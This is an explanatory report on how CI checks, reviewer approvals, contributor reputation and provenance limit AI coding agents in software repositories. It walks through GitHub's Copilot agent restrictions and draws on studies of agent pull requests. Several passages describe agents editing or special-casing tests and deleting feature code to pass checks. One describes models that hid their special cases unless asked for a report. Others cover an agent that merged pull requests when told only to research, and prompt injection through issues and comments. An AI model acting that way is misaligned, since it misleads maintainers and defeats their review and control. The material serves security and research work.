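# Checks, contributor reputation and provenance as limits on AI coding agents in software repositories

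## How an agent's change reaches users, and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run commands and propose changes to software with little or no step-by-step human direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent. Many software projects accept code from strangers, so they had ways to control incoming changes long before agents appeared. These controls are gates, meaning conditions that must hold before a change or a finished software package moves to the next stage. Some gates are automated checks and rules, while others rely on evidence about the contributor or on signed records of how a change or package was made.

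An agent's change usually reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can check, discuss, merge or close. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). That 40% was about 110 million pull requests. The report's activity totals generally include private projects as well as public ones, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so the 40% is a minimum, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The visible share on public projects alone is lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 public pull requests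 in late November and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them, though Amplifying's October count across 32 programming languages found 30.1%. Both counts miss agents that leave no public mark.

### One bug fix, from request to installation

In this invented example, a small open-source library converts written dates into a form that programs can calculate with. It reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March for every user, although in Britain that date means 3 April. A developer whose employer uses the library, and who has never contributed to it, asks a coding agent to fix the bug. Fixing bugs is ordinary work for an agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified 213 merged pull requests from the first months of Claude Code and found that bug fixes were the most common kind, at 31.0%.

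The library lives in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Only maintainers can accept changes there, so the agent works in a fork, the developer's own copy. The model cannot touch files itself, so a program called a harness gives it the task and runs the commands it requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model requests an action, the harness performs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before its next request. The agent finds the faulty function, writes a test with a British date, watches the test fail and edits the code until it passes. It also adds a dependency, a package by somebody else that the library will now need. The package is a table of date conventions by country.

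An agent can already be stopped on the developer's own machine, where many harnesses can ask the user whether it may run a sensitive command. A user who trusts the agent, or has confined it to a sandbox, can tell the harness to approve everything without asking.

The agent saves its work as a commit, a recorded set of edits with a message and an author's name. The commit sits on a branch, a line of work separate from the project's main version. The commit may not show whether an agent wrote it. Agents often add a line that names them as co-author, but users can turn such traces off in the settings, as Robbes and colleagues note.

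Now the agent opens a pull request, and the maintainers have to decide who is proposing the change and how much attention to give it. The account name only partly identifies the proposer. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the agents Copilot and Devin act through dedicated bot accounts, whereas Codex, Claude Code and Cursor open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. In this example, the maintainers see a person's account with no history in the project. They might look for a reputation signal, meaning evidence about a contributor that helps them decide how to treat a new contribution. Recommendations and past merges are both reputation signals, and the tool Good Egg turns past merges into a score. Or the maintainers might require a human to do something. AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, requires contributors to sign a legal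 agreement in a browser, which agents do badly, and closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* recommends this requirement because it brings a person back into the process.

The pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A file in the repository, called the workflow, specifies what the CI system runs, when, and with which permissions. The machine that runs a workflow is called the runner. Common jobs format the code, run its tests and try it with the programs around it, as Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes. The security scanners that GitHub attached to its own coding agent in October 2025 search new code for patterns of vulnerability, compare new dependencies with a database of known flaws, and look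 for exposed secrets (passwords, keys and similar values that a project has to keep hidden), according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Maintainers can make any such job a required check, which must pass before anyone can merge the change. These jobs all assess what the change does, such as whether it handles British dates, breaks American ones or brings in a package with a known vulnerability.

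CI has a second gate because running the tests in a stranger's pull request means running the stranger's code on the project's runner. Someone must decide beforehand whether that code may run and what it can access. A job usually carries a token, a credential that lets its holder act on a repository or registry within stated permissions. On GitHub, a job for a fork's pull request normally gets a read-only token and no secrets. Some projects want automation that can do more, such as label outsiders' pull requests, so they use a privileged trigger, a workflow setting that runs a job with the main repository's permissions in response to an outsider's action. Jobs may also share a build cache, which stores downloaded or partly built files for later jobs to reuse. If a job with few permissions can write to a cache that a job with many permissions reads, files can pass from the first job to the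 second without a pull request.

After the checks pass, a maintainer may review the change. The maintainer considers whether the code is correct, and also whether the project wants it and will maintain it for years. The repository may name a code owner, a person or team responsible for particular files, and require their approval before a merge. In the example, the code owner for the dependency list might well object that a table of date formats doesn't justify another outside package. Amplifying looked at 268 merged agent pull requests from late July to late August 2026, in public repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars, and found that 44% had a human reviewer other than the author.

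If the maintainer approves and merges the change, the commit joins the main branch. This branch can have its own rules, for example that nobody may edit it directly or that two people must approve each change. A change can be stopped here if it did not follow the process the project requires. Source provenance is a record of who proposed and approved a change, and which repository rules were in force.

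Most users install a package and never see the repository. A release workflow builds the package from the main branch, but the package is a separate file and could contain something that the source does not. Build provenance addresses this risk with a record of which build system made the package, from which source and with which settings. Projects usually rely on SLSA, a framework of requirements for such records, and Sigstore, a set of signing tools.

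Such a record is of little use if anyone can forge it, so the build system adds a digital signature. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who vouches for the file and that it hasn't changed since it was signed. A signed, machine-readable statement about a piece of software is called an attestation.

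The workflow uploads the package to a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The registry must check that the sender is allowed to publish under that package name. For years, senders proved this with a stored password or a long-lived token. With trusted publishing, a named workflow receives a short-lived credential instead, so there is no stored password or token to steal.

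Weeks later, at another company, a second agent is building a booking site that needs to read dates. When it requests the date library, the package manager downloads the new version together with the table of date conventions. Some packages run code during installation, and others only when a program first uses them. Either way, the last decision is whether to run this version on this machine, and the agent or its user can check signatures, provenance and known flaws before deciding. The table deserves the same attention as the library because it has different maintainers and went through different checks, none of which anyone at the date library controlled.

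### Three questions

Most of these gates help somebody find out one of three things. Checks show what a change does. Reputation bears on who proposes it, and provenance on how it was made. (Permissions are a little different, since they limit the damage whatever the answers turn out to be.)

Checks, contributor reputation and provenance are evidence of different things, though people easily treat one as proof of another. If the date fix passes every test, the maintainers know how the code behaves on the dates in the tests, but they know nothing about the developer or about situations the tests don't cover. A contributor with two hundred merged changes can still misunderstand British dates, submit an agent's work without reading it, or lose control of the account to a thief. If the project merges a faulty fix and builds it correctly, the build provenance is true, but the package still contains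 the fault.

Answering no to one question also doesn't settle the other two. A newcomer's fix may be perfect, and a package that a maintainer built on a laptop without provenance may be identical to the one the release workflow would have made.

### Four positions an agent can hold

The agent in the example wrote the change, and nearly every gate before the merge applies to a change's author: the conditions for opening a pull request, the limits on its CI jobs, the required checks, the review and the rules of the main branch.

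Agents also work as reviewers. GitHub's Copilot can give one change to several AI reviewers and combine their findings, and its most thorough tier uses eight reviewers across three models, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Those reviewers comment on changes, whereas Anthropic's Claude Ship includes an agent that can approve routine changes under a policy the team writes as a file in the repository, according to WAM's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship* (2026). The checks that matter for a reviewing agent are the rules on whose approval is valid and who may edit the policy. Agents may well write and review the same pull request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls this closed-loop AI review, and adds that a human may have reviewed the same change without appearing in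 its data.

An agent can also be a worker inside the build system, started by a workflow to do tasks such as sorting bug reports or explaining failed tests. AutoGPT's maintainers once used Claude Code to comment on failures, which, according to GitHub, added another broad credential to CI. Review does little to restrain a worker because much of what it does never becomes a pull request. The workflow's permissions restrain it by limiting who can trigger it, what its token allows, and which secrets and caches it can reach.

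The booking-site agent was an installer. An installer acts after the library's checks and review are over. It can still look at what the registry publishes about a package, verify signatures and attestations, refuse versions that its user has not listed, and ask permission through its harness. The same agent can be both an author and an installer. The agent that fixed the date bug was an installer when it fetched the table of conventions, and an author again a minute later.

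### Three threats

An honest agent can still make mistakes. It might assume that every date written in English uses the British format, and so break the library for American users. The error is in the proposed code, where a test or a careful reader can find it.

Text can also mislead an agent whose user is honest. Agents read bug reports, web pages, code comments and package documentation, much of it written by strangers. In a prompt injection, a stranger puts text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the stranger instead of its user. The stranger can then act with whatever permissions the agent has. Even an excellent record for the account behind the agent is no protection, because the account's owner didn't intend the attack.

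In the remaining case, an attacker runs the agent from the start, so there is no honest user to notice that something has gone wrong. If a project's workflows are public, the attacker can read the checks and prepare a change that passes them. The attacker can also have the agent make small, useful fixes for months to build up a good record before submitting the malicious change.

A mistake by the agent, manipulation by an outsider and malice by the developer can look the same in the code. If the table of date conventions turns out to be malicious, the agent may have confused its name with that of a reputable package, followed a recommendation in a comment under the bug report, or been run by the developer who wrote the table. In each case the pull request contains the same added line, and the maintainers should remove it. If the agent confused the names, they can stop there. If it followed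 the comment, they also need to delete the comment and check what else the agent could have reached while following a stranger's instructions. If the developer wrote the table, they need to review everything that account ever contributed.

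## GitHub's Copilot cloud agent: limits on branches, approval and workflow runs

Copilot cloud agent is a coding agent that runs on GitHub's servers instead of on a developer's machine. (GitHub called it Copilot coding agent until spring 2026.) A developer gives it a task, often by assigning it an issue (a bug report or request filed in the repository), and the agent returns a pull request. Because GitHub runs both the agent and the site that hosts the code, it can impose limits without each project having to set them up.

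### From task to merge

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the date library from the earlier example, and Ana assigns Copilot the bug report about British dates.

Only someone with write access, meaning permission to change the repository, can set the agent to work, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. A stranger therefore can't steer the agent by commenting on its pull request. The bug report Ana assigns to the agent is less protected, because a stranger may have written it. GitHub removes hidden text, such as comments that a browser doesn't display, but the agent still reads the visible text, so Ana has to notice any strange instruction in it.

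The agent works in a sandbox on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, with a firewall and read-only access to the repository, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. It pushes (uploads) its commits to a single branch. For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/". If a user mentions @copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that request's branch instead. Its credentials allow only simple pushes, and it can't run Git commands directly, which presumably stops it from rewriting a branch's history.

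At first, the agent answered such a comment by opening a second pull request, so the original stayed unchanged until someone accepted the new changes (GitHub, 2025). By default, the agent now commits directly to the existing branch, though users can ask for a separate pull request. Committing directly saves time and removes one point at which a person had to decide whether to accept the changes. In both cases, branch rules and required checks still protect the main branch, because they apply to the agent too.

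Copilot opens its pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready for review. The agent can't mark a pull request ready, approve it or merge it. If it could do all three, one instruction from Ana might put code on the main branch before anyone had looked at it.

Ana's own approval doesn't count towards the required number. Many projects require an approval from somebody other than the author, and the author on record here is Copilot. If GitHub counted Ana's approval, she could order a change, approve it herself and so meet a rule that exists to involve a second person. Ben has to approve it instead. The same rule would hinder a thief who had stolen Ana's account and used it to give Copilot orders. (GitHub's pages differ on whether Ana can't approve at all or can approve without effect, but the merge stays blocked in both versions.)

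GitHub extends this rule to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. It attributes their pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them. Administrators can also require one more approval than usual for work started from a Microsoft Teams chat, according to The AI Wire's *GitHub Copilot cloud agent available in Microsoft Teams public preview* (2026).

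### Why workflows wait for a click

When Copilot pushes to a pull request, the project's workflows don't start by default. Someone with write access first has to click "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats outside contributors to open-source projects the same way.

Requiring approval for workflow runs matters more for Copilot's code than for a stranger's in one respect, because Copilot's branch is in the main repository, not a fork. Its jobs can therefore receive the same secrets and permissions as jobs for the maintainers' own branches. The approval requirement protects those secrets and permissions but does little for the main branch, which has its own rules. Approving a run is also a separate decision from approving the change, so Ana can sensibly run code that she would never merge. GitHub requires only write access to approve a run, so she can start it without Ben.

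Requiring approval delays test results, because someone must click again after every push. On 13 March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval, so that workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub gave faster feedback as the reason in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* and acknowledged that the setting carries risks. On the settings page, it warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Human approval remains the default in GitHub's later guide, *Review output from Copilot*.

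### A pull request that edits a workflow file

Ana now asks Copilot to test the date library on the newest version of Python. The agent edits the workflow file so that the test job installs that version. One test, which checks that the library can upload a release, fails because it has no credentials. Copilot fixes this by giving the test job the token the project uses to publish to the registry. The new Python version also requires a newer release of a testing package, and nobody on the project knows yet that an attacker has recently taken over that package.

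By default, workflows don't run when Copilot pushes changes. Ana sees the button to run them and opens the list of changes, where GitHub advises her to be especially alert to edits in the directory that holds workflow files. She notices that a test job is about to receive the publishing token and tells Copilot to remove the token from that job. When she starts the workflows, the malicious package still runs, but it can't access the token. If Ana clicks the button without reading the changes, the package runs with access to the token despite the approval step.

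Under the relaxed setting, Copilot's push starts the job. On an ordinary pull request, GitHub runs the pull request's version of the workflow file, so the edit takes effect before anyone merges it. The malicious package can copy the token within minutes, and the tests may have passed by the time Ana opens the pull request. Ben can still refuse to approve it, which keeps the main branch clean, but the attacker can use the token to publish their own version of the library directly to the registry. Ana and Ben then have to revoke the token and look for releases that neither of them made.

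An administrator who is thinking of skipping the approval might check the current workflows, find that the test jobs use no secrets and conclude that the risk is small. That check isn't enough, because a pull request can change what a job asks for. It is more useful to ask what the repository holds that a job could obtain. An experimental project with no stored secrets risks little, while a widely installed library with a publishing token risks a great deal. (Privileged triggers add dangers of their own, which attackers exploited in February 2026.)

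### Limits that a project can loosen

The agent pushes to one branch with restricted credentials, and it can't mark its work as ready, approve it or merge it. GitHub describes no way to turn off these particular limits. GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) that it also signs the agent's commits, which confirms where they came from.

Other limits depend on the repository's administrators. They can customize or disable the firewall, and turn off the security scans and AI review that Copilot's code goes through before the agent finishes. Automations ignore events from people without write access by default, but administrators can change this. The rule about Ana's approval matters only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, she can mark Copilot's draft as ready and merge it alone, without having to read it.

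A change in September 2026 made the approval rule harder to assess. Until then, Copilot code review, GitHub's reviewing agent, could only comment. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let it give approvals that count towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including the cloud agent.

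GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for changes that the cloud agent wrote. If there is none, Copilot could write a change in a project that requires one approval, and Copilot's reviewer could supply the approval that Ana cannot. Ana would then only have to merge the change, and the project would satisfy its rule without a second person. Administrators can reduce this risk by preventing the reviewer from approving changes to workflow files and other sensitive paths.

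The reviewer also reads its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub designed it this way so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. This problem is small while the reviewer only comments, but it grows once the reviewer's approval counts.

In a November post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub estimated that the reviewer finds from 57% of real issues on its cheapest tier to 67% on its most thorough. GitHub compared the reviewer's findings with those of other agents and people. The total excludes problems that everyone missed, so the true share may be lower.

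### Agents that work through a person's account

Claude Code works through the developer's account, so it can do whatever that account can do on GitHub. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this worked out at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead and two engineers review code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a single administrator account.

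From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, had a passing required check and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent session through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision for some of these approvals and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

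The sessions could also change the rules they worked under. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. In August an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Copilot cloud agent's restrictions prevent both, whatever its instructions are.

They don't guarantee that a person makes the second approval, though. GitHub can check that Ben's account approved Ana's Copilot pull request, but if Ben lets an agent use his account, the agent may have given the approval. Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts, listing only people as code owners, requiring a code owner's approval, and keeping the credentials used for approval away from agents. Bashi AI had not yet tried this.

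Some other vendors let agents approve changes. Anthropic does so in Claude Ship, although its internal review agents only comment, as Manji notes. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, has an approval agent with a setting for the maximum risk it may accept. In the forum post *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a user reported that the agent had refused to approve a low-risk change by Cursor's cloud agent because an expected review comment was missing. The user couldn't tell whether this was a bug or a policy.

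### How carefully people review agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public repositories with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review on 61% of them. It is unclear whether agents' pull requests are neglected more than people's. In repositories that had both kinds, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's went without a review. By the study's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

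The reviews differed more in who wrote them and what they said. People were the only reviewers on 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included brief ones such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which Duma and colleagues put in the same category as detailed comments on the code.

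*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5% of its human ones. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%, had review comments. These figures don't measure how closely anyone read the changes, because a maintainer who studies a change and merges it without comment is counted the same as one who never opened it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more fixing.

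The counts also depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that if the agent is the author, the person who requested the work is an independent reviewer, and independent review has then become more common than it was for human-written code. GitHub's approval rule instead treats that person as an author, which seems safer. If Ana wrongly tells Copilot that every date in English puts the day first, she probably won't notice the error in the result, but Ben might.

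In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) would drop the human approval for most changes. He argues that for bug fixes, dependency updates and other ordinary commits, an agent's sign-off on tests, security scans and style is sufficient, and that asking for more is wasteful. The two engineers at Bashi AI partly support this view. One told Manji that they usually read a good part of a change but not every line, and that approving a change again when nothing in it had changed took almost no effort. Both found review of little use when it covered only the changed lines.

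Both also found it useful to test a change against something outside those lines, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a test from an agent-built pull request five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed CI. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub counted both as plain approvals, and both changes reached the main branch before anyone made the fix.

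## What passing the checks shows: evidence from agents' pull requests

A project's tests and workflow files usually sit in the same repository as its code, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit the checks its change has to pass. Suppose an agent is moving a date library to the newest version of Python and one test fails. The agent could correct the code, change the answer the test expects, mark the test to be skipped, or edit the workflow so that a failure no longer stops the job. All of these end in a pass, and any of them might be right, because tests go out of date and workflows have to change with the project. A maintainer who sees only the pass can't tell which one the agent did.

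### How often agents edit CI files

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) counted these edits in AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Ghaleb used the October 2025 version, which has 33,596 pull requests by five agents. He searched 711,923 file changes for YAML, a text format used for workflow files and many other settings, and then used file names to pick out the files of 24 CI services.

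Agents changed YAML files 23,161 times, and 7,817 of those changes were to CI files, nearly all for GitHub Actions. CI files made up about 1.1% of all file changes. The 3.25% that the paper's abstract gives for CI files is the share for all YAML files. About 7% of the pull requests (2,383) edited a CI file.

Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that edited CI files and 71.80% of those that didn't. Ghaleb also collected 99,930 completed workflow runs and compared their success rates.

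| Agent | Merged, CI files edited | Merged, CI files not edited | Runs succeeded, CI files edited | Runs succeeded, CI files not edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% | 64.00% | 64.12% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% | 83.16% | 81.26% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% | 78.44% | 72.36% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% | 83.13% | 79.10% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% | 74.75% | 68.77% |
| All five | 67.77% | 71.80% | 75.59% | 74.87% |

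Copilot's merge rate was 17.75 percentage points higher when it edited CI files. (The abstract gives 15.63, which doesn't match the rates in the table.) Devin and Claude Code also had higher merge rates when they edited CI files, although Claude Code's difference could easily be due to chance.

The overall merge rate is still lower for CI edits because the two groups contain different mixes of agents. Codex has the highest merge rates and edits CI files least often, so it makes up a larger share of the pull requests that leave those files alone and raises their average merge rate. In a hypothetical sample of only Codex and Copilot pull requests, with each agent's real merge rates, maintainers merge about 70 of every 100 ordinary pull requests if Codex opens 70 of them. If Codex opens 40 of every 100 that edit CI files, maintainers merge about 66. If Codex opened 70 of those too, they would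 merge 71 or 72, slightly more than for ordinary changes. The four-point gap in the real data is therefore weak evidence of how maintainers treat CI edits by any particular agent.

The overall difference in successful runs is less than one percentage point and could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' CI edits are as reliable as their ordinary code and suggests that most of these edits may not need extra scrutiny.

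The success rates can't support that advice, because an edit to a workflow can change what counts as success. Suppose the date library's workflow runs its tests on five versions of Python, and the agent removes the version on which they fail. The next run succeeds, and it looks the same in Ghaleb's data as a run that succeeded because the agent repaired the code. Somebody would have to read the edit or run the old workflow on the new code to see whether the new check is as strict as the old one, but Ghaleb compared only the outcomes. Ghaleb suggests that the agents whose runs succeeded more often after CI edits took more care, tested more or made simpler changes, but weaker checks could produce the same result.

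### Code and infrastructure in one pull request

A weakened check is most likely to remain if nobody reads the edit that weakened it. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) covers 26,999 merged pull requests from two datasets, all from June and July 2025. In each dataset, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, meaning CI files, deployment scripts, and server and container settings. Roughly three quarters of these changed CI files.

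When a pull request changes the workflow that is supposed to validate it, a pass is no longer independent evidence about the new code. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure.

They matched each of these pull requests with one by the same agent that changed only application code. The paired pull requests had similar numbers of application files and used the same kind of programming language, and either both included tests or neither did. In the larger dataset (687 pairs), 43.1% of the mixed changes and 47.2% of the code-only changes merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author. In the smaller one (80 pairs), the figures were 56.2% and 42.5%, a difference that could just about be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether touching infrastructure makes maintainers more or less likely to look, but many of the agents' changes merged without a recorded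 review. In the smaller dataset, 19.0% of people's mixed changes merged this way.

Soualhi and Suleiman also found that, among contributors without write access, 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review but only 63.6% of agents' did. This comparison may exaggerate how much reviewers neglect agents' pull requests, because a bot account such as Copilot's may look like an outsider in the data even when a maintainer started the agent.

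### Whether a passing change is correct

Even if an agent doesn't alter the checks, passing them is limited evidence that its code is correct, because a test can catch errors only in code that it runs. A pass is still some evidence, since *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found more CI and test failures among agents' unmerged pull requests than among merged ones.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) reran the test suites for 1,877 merged agent pull requests in Java and Python to measure how much of the agents' code the tests run. Without the agents' own tests, the suites ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so they would have passed almost regardless of what those lines did. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the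 agent's tests increased the share of changed lines run in only 22.5% of the Python cases and 35.9% of the Java ones, though some of the Java changes already had full coverage. Coverage was weakest in error-handling blocks, where more than 80% of the lines were never run in both languages.

A maintainer might also reject a change that passes good tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions to 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. METR asked four active maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written the patches. Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests.

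The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR scaled the models' acceptance rates to this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and they would not have merged about half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

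The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, a chance people normally get, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's gap may well be smaller. I don't expect it to vanish, because ordinary tests don't measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project.

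Tests can also reject correct solutions. When OpenAI explained why it no longer uses this benchmark, it described a test that fails many valid solutions because it requires a function with a particular name, which a correct solution doesn't need. Such failures may be uncommon. METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Passing tests seem to be weaker evidence that a program works as the program gets larger. In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that used those features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests and often did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold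 increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. That label seems too broad, since an agent may simply have failed to make the features work together. It does fit one agent that submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its compiler.

### Agents that alter or work around tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests so that they contradicted the written task, then told agents to follow the task. An honest agent should therefore fail, and a pass means the agent took a shortcut. When one expected answer was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter, self-contained problems.

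Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others special-cased the tests by writing code that checks for a test's input and returns the expected answer. In the date library, a special case might convert 03/04/2026 correctly for British users and get every other British date wrong. The test file would be unchanged, so the agent wouldn't have broken a rule against editing tests.

In November 2026, Ghosh (*Truthgate*, 2026) gave the shorter problems to three newer Claude models and reran the tests where the models couldn't reach them. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, always by special-casing. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed every special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 special cases.

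It isn't clear whether more capable models take more shortcuts. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that they did in ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, whereas SpecBench found the opposite. In Ghosh's experiment, the mid-sized model took the most shortcuts.

An agent can also satisfy a check by removing the code that the check examines. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and asked agents to find and fix them. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, removed the violations in 100 of 125 runs, all of which would have passed a check that tested only for violations. In 44 of those 100 runs, it did so by removing part of the new feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file.

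These experiments make shortcuts unusually tempting, and merged changes in real projects look more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of similar size, pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often than human-written ones and modified or deleted existing tests less often. The odds of a deletion were 23% to 49% lower, depending on the kind of change. This is good evidence that agents don't routinely get their changes merged by deleting tests. The comparison doesn't cover deletions that reviewers rejected, and it can't detect special cases written to pass the tests, because those are in the program's code.

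### Protecting the checks, and what it costs

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects require a code owner's approval for changes to workflow files and turn off automatic merging for them. GitHub by default requires approval to run workflows for Copilot, which protects secrets but doesn't prevent changes that weaken a check. Changes to the list of code owners also need a code owner's approval. Otherwise one pull request could remove the rule protecting workflow files, and the next could weaken a workflow.

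Requiring review takes up reviewers' time and delays merging. In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, agents' mixed changes merged in a median of about half an hour when nobody reviewed them. With a review, the median was 15.6 hours in one dataset and 49.8 in the other. Review probably didn't cause all of that delay, because difficult changes attract more reviewers. The extra work looks manageable for workflow files, since only about 7% of the pull requests in Ghaleb's data edited any CI file. But about 60% of the pull requests that Milanese and colleagues studied changed test code, so an owner of every test file would have to approve most of the project's work, and might soon stop reading it carefully. A project could instead keep its most important tests in a separate directory and require the owner's approval only for changes to those.

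Another fix is to define the check outside the repository, in a second repository or an outside service that the pull request's author can't change. If the agent then deletes a Python version from the local workflow file, the required check still tests that version. This doesn't help if the outside check runs tests that the agent can edit, so the tests need protection too. An outside check also slows legitimate changes. When the project decides to drop an old Python version, somebody with access has to update the check, and contributors may struggle to see why their changes fail.

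Wynter's experiment gives a rough estimate of what an outside checker costs. The agents received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial tool, and could not edit the project's rule files. The average cost per change, excluding licences, rose from $0.91 to $1.73 for Fable 5.1 and from $0.06 to $0.17 for Sonnet 5.5. The share of runs that fixed every violation and kept the feature working rose from 45% to 93% for Fable and from 46% to 90% for Sonnet. Wynter's company sells the tool. The findings also included the location of each violation, so the improvement doesn't come only from preventing the agents from changing the check.

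A project can also stop the author from editing the tests, for example by restoring the original test files before each run. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, it worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop special-casing. Protecting the tests can also block a correct change. If the date library has an old test that expects 4 March for every user, no fix for the British bug can pass until someone with access corrects the test.

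Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. An open-source project would have to keep such tests outside its public repository, and contributors would get less help in understanding a failure. Someone would also have to write the tests. SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task on top of 59 visible ones, plus a working program for each task to show that both sets can be passed. It needs that much because it tests whole programs, and a small library would need far fewer tests.

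Instructions take much less effort. In Ghosh's experiment, a single sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person when a task seemed faulty, which reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on tasks with contradictory tests but made much less difference to Opus 4.1. Maintainers can add both measures to their own agents' instructions, but they can't know whether a stranger has done the same.

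## The hackerbot-claw attacks of February 2026 on pull-request workflows

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked public projects whose workflows had permissions over the main repository and either ran strangers' code or inserted strangers' text into commands. The attacks didn't require a maintainer to merge anything.

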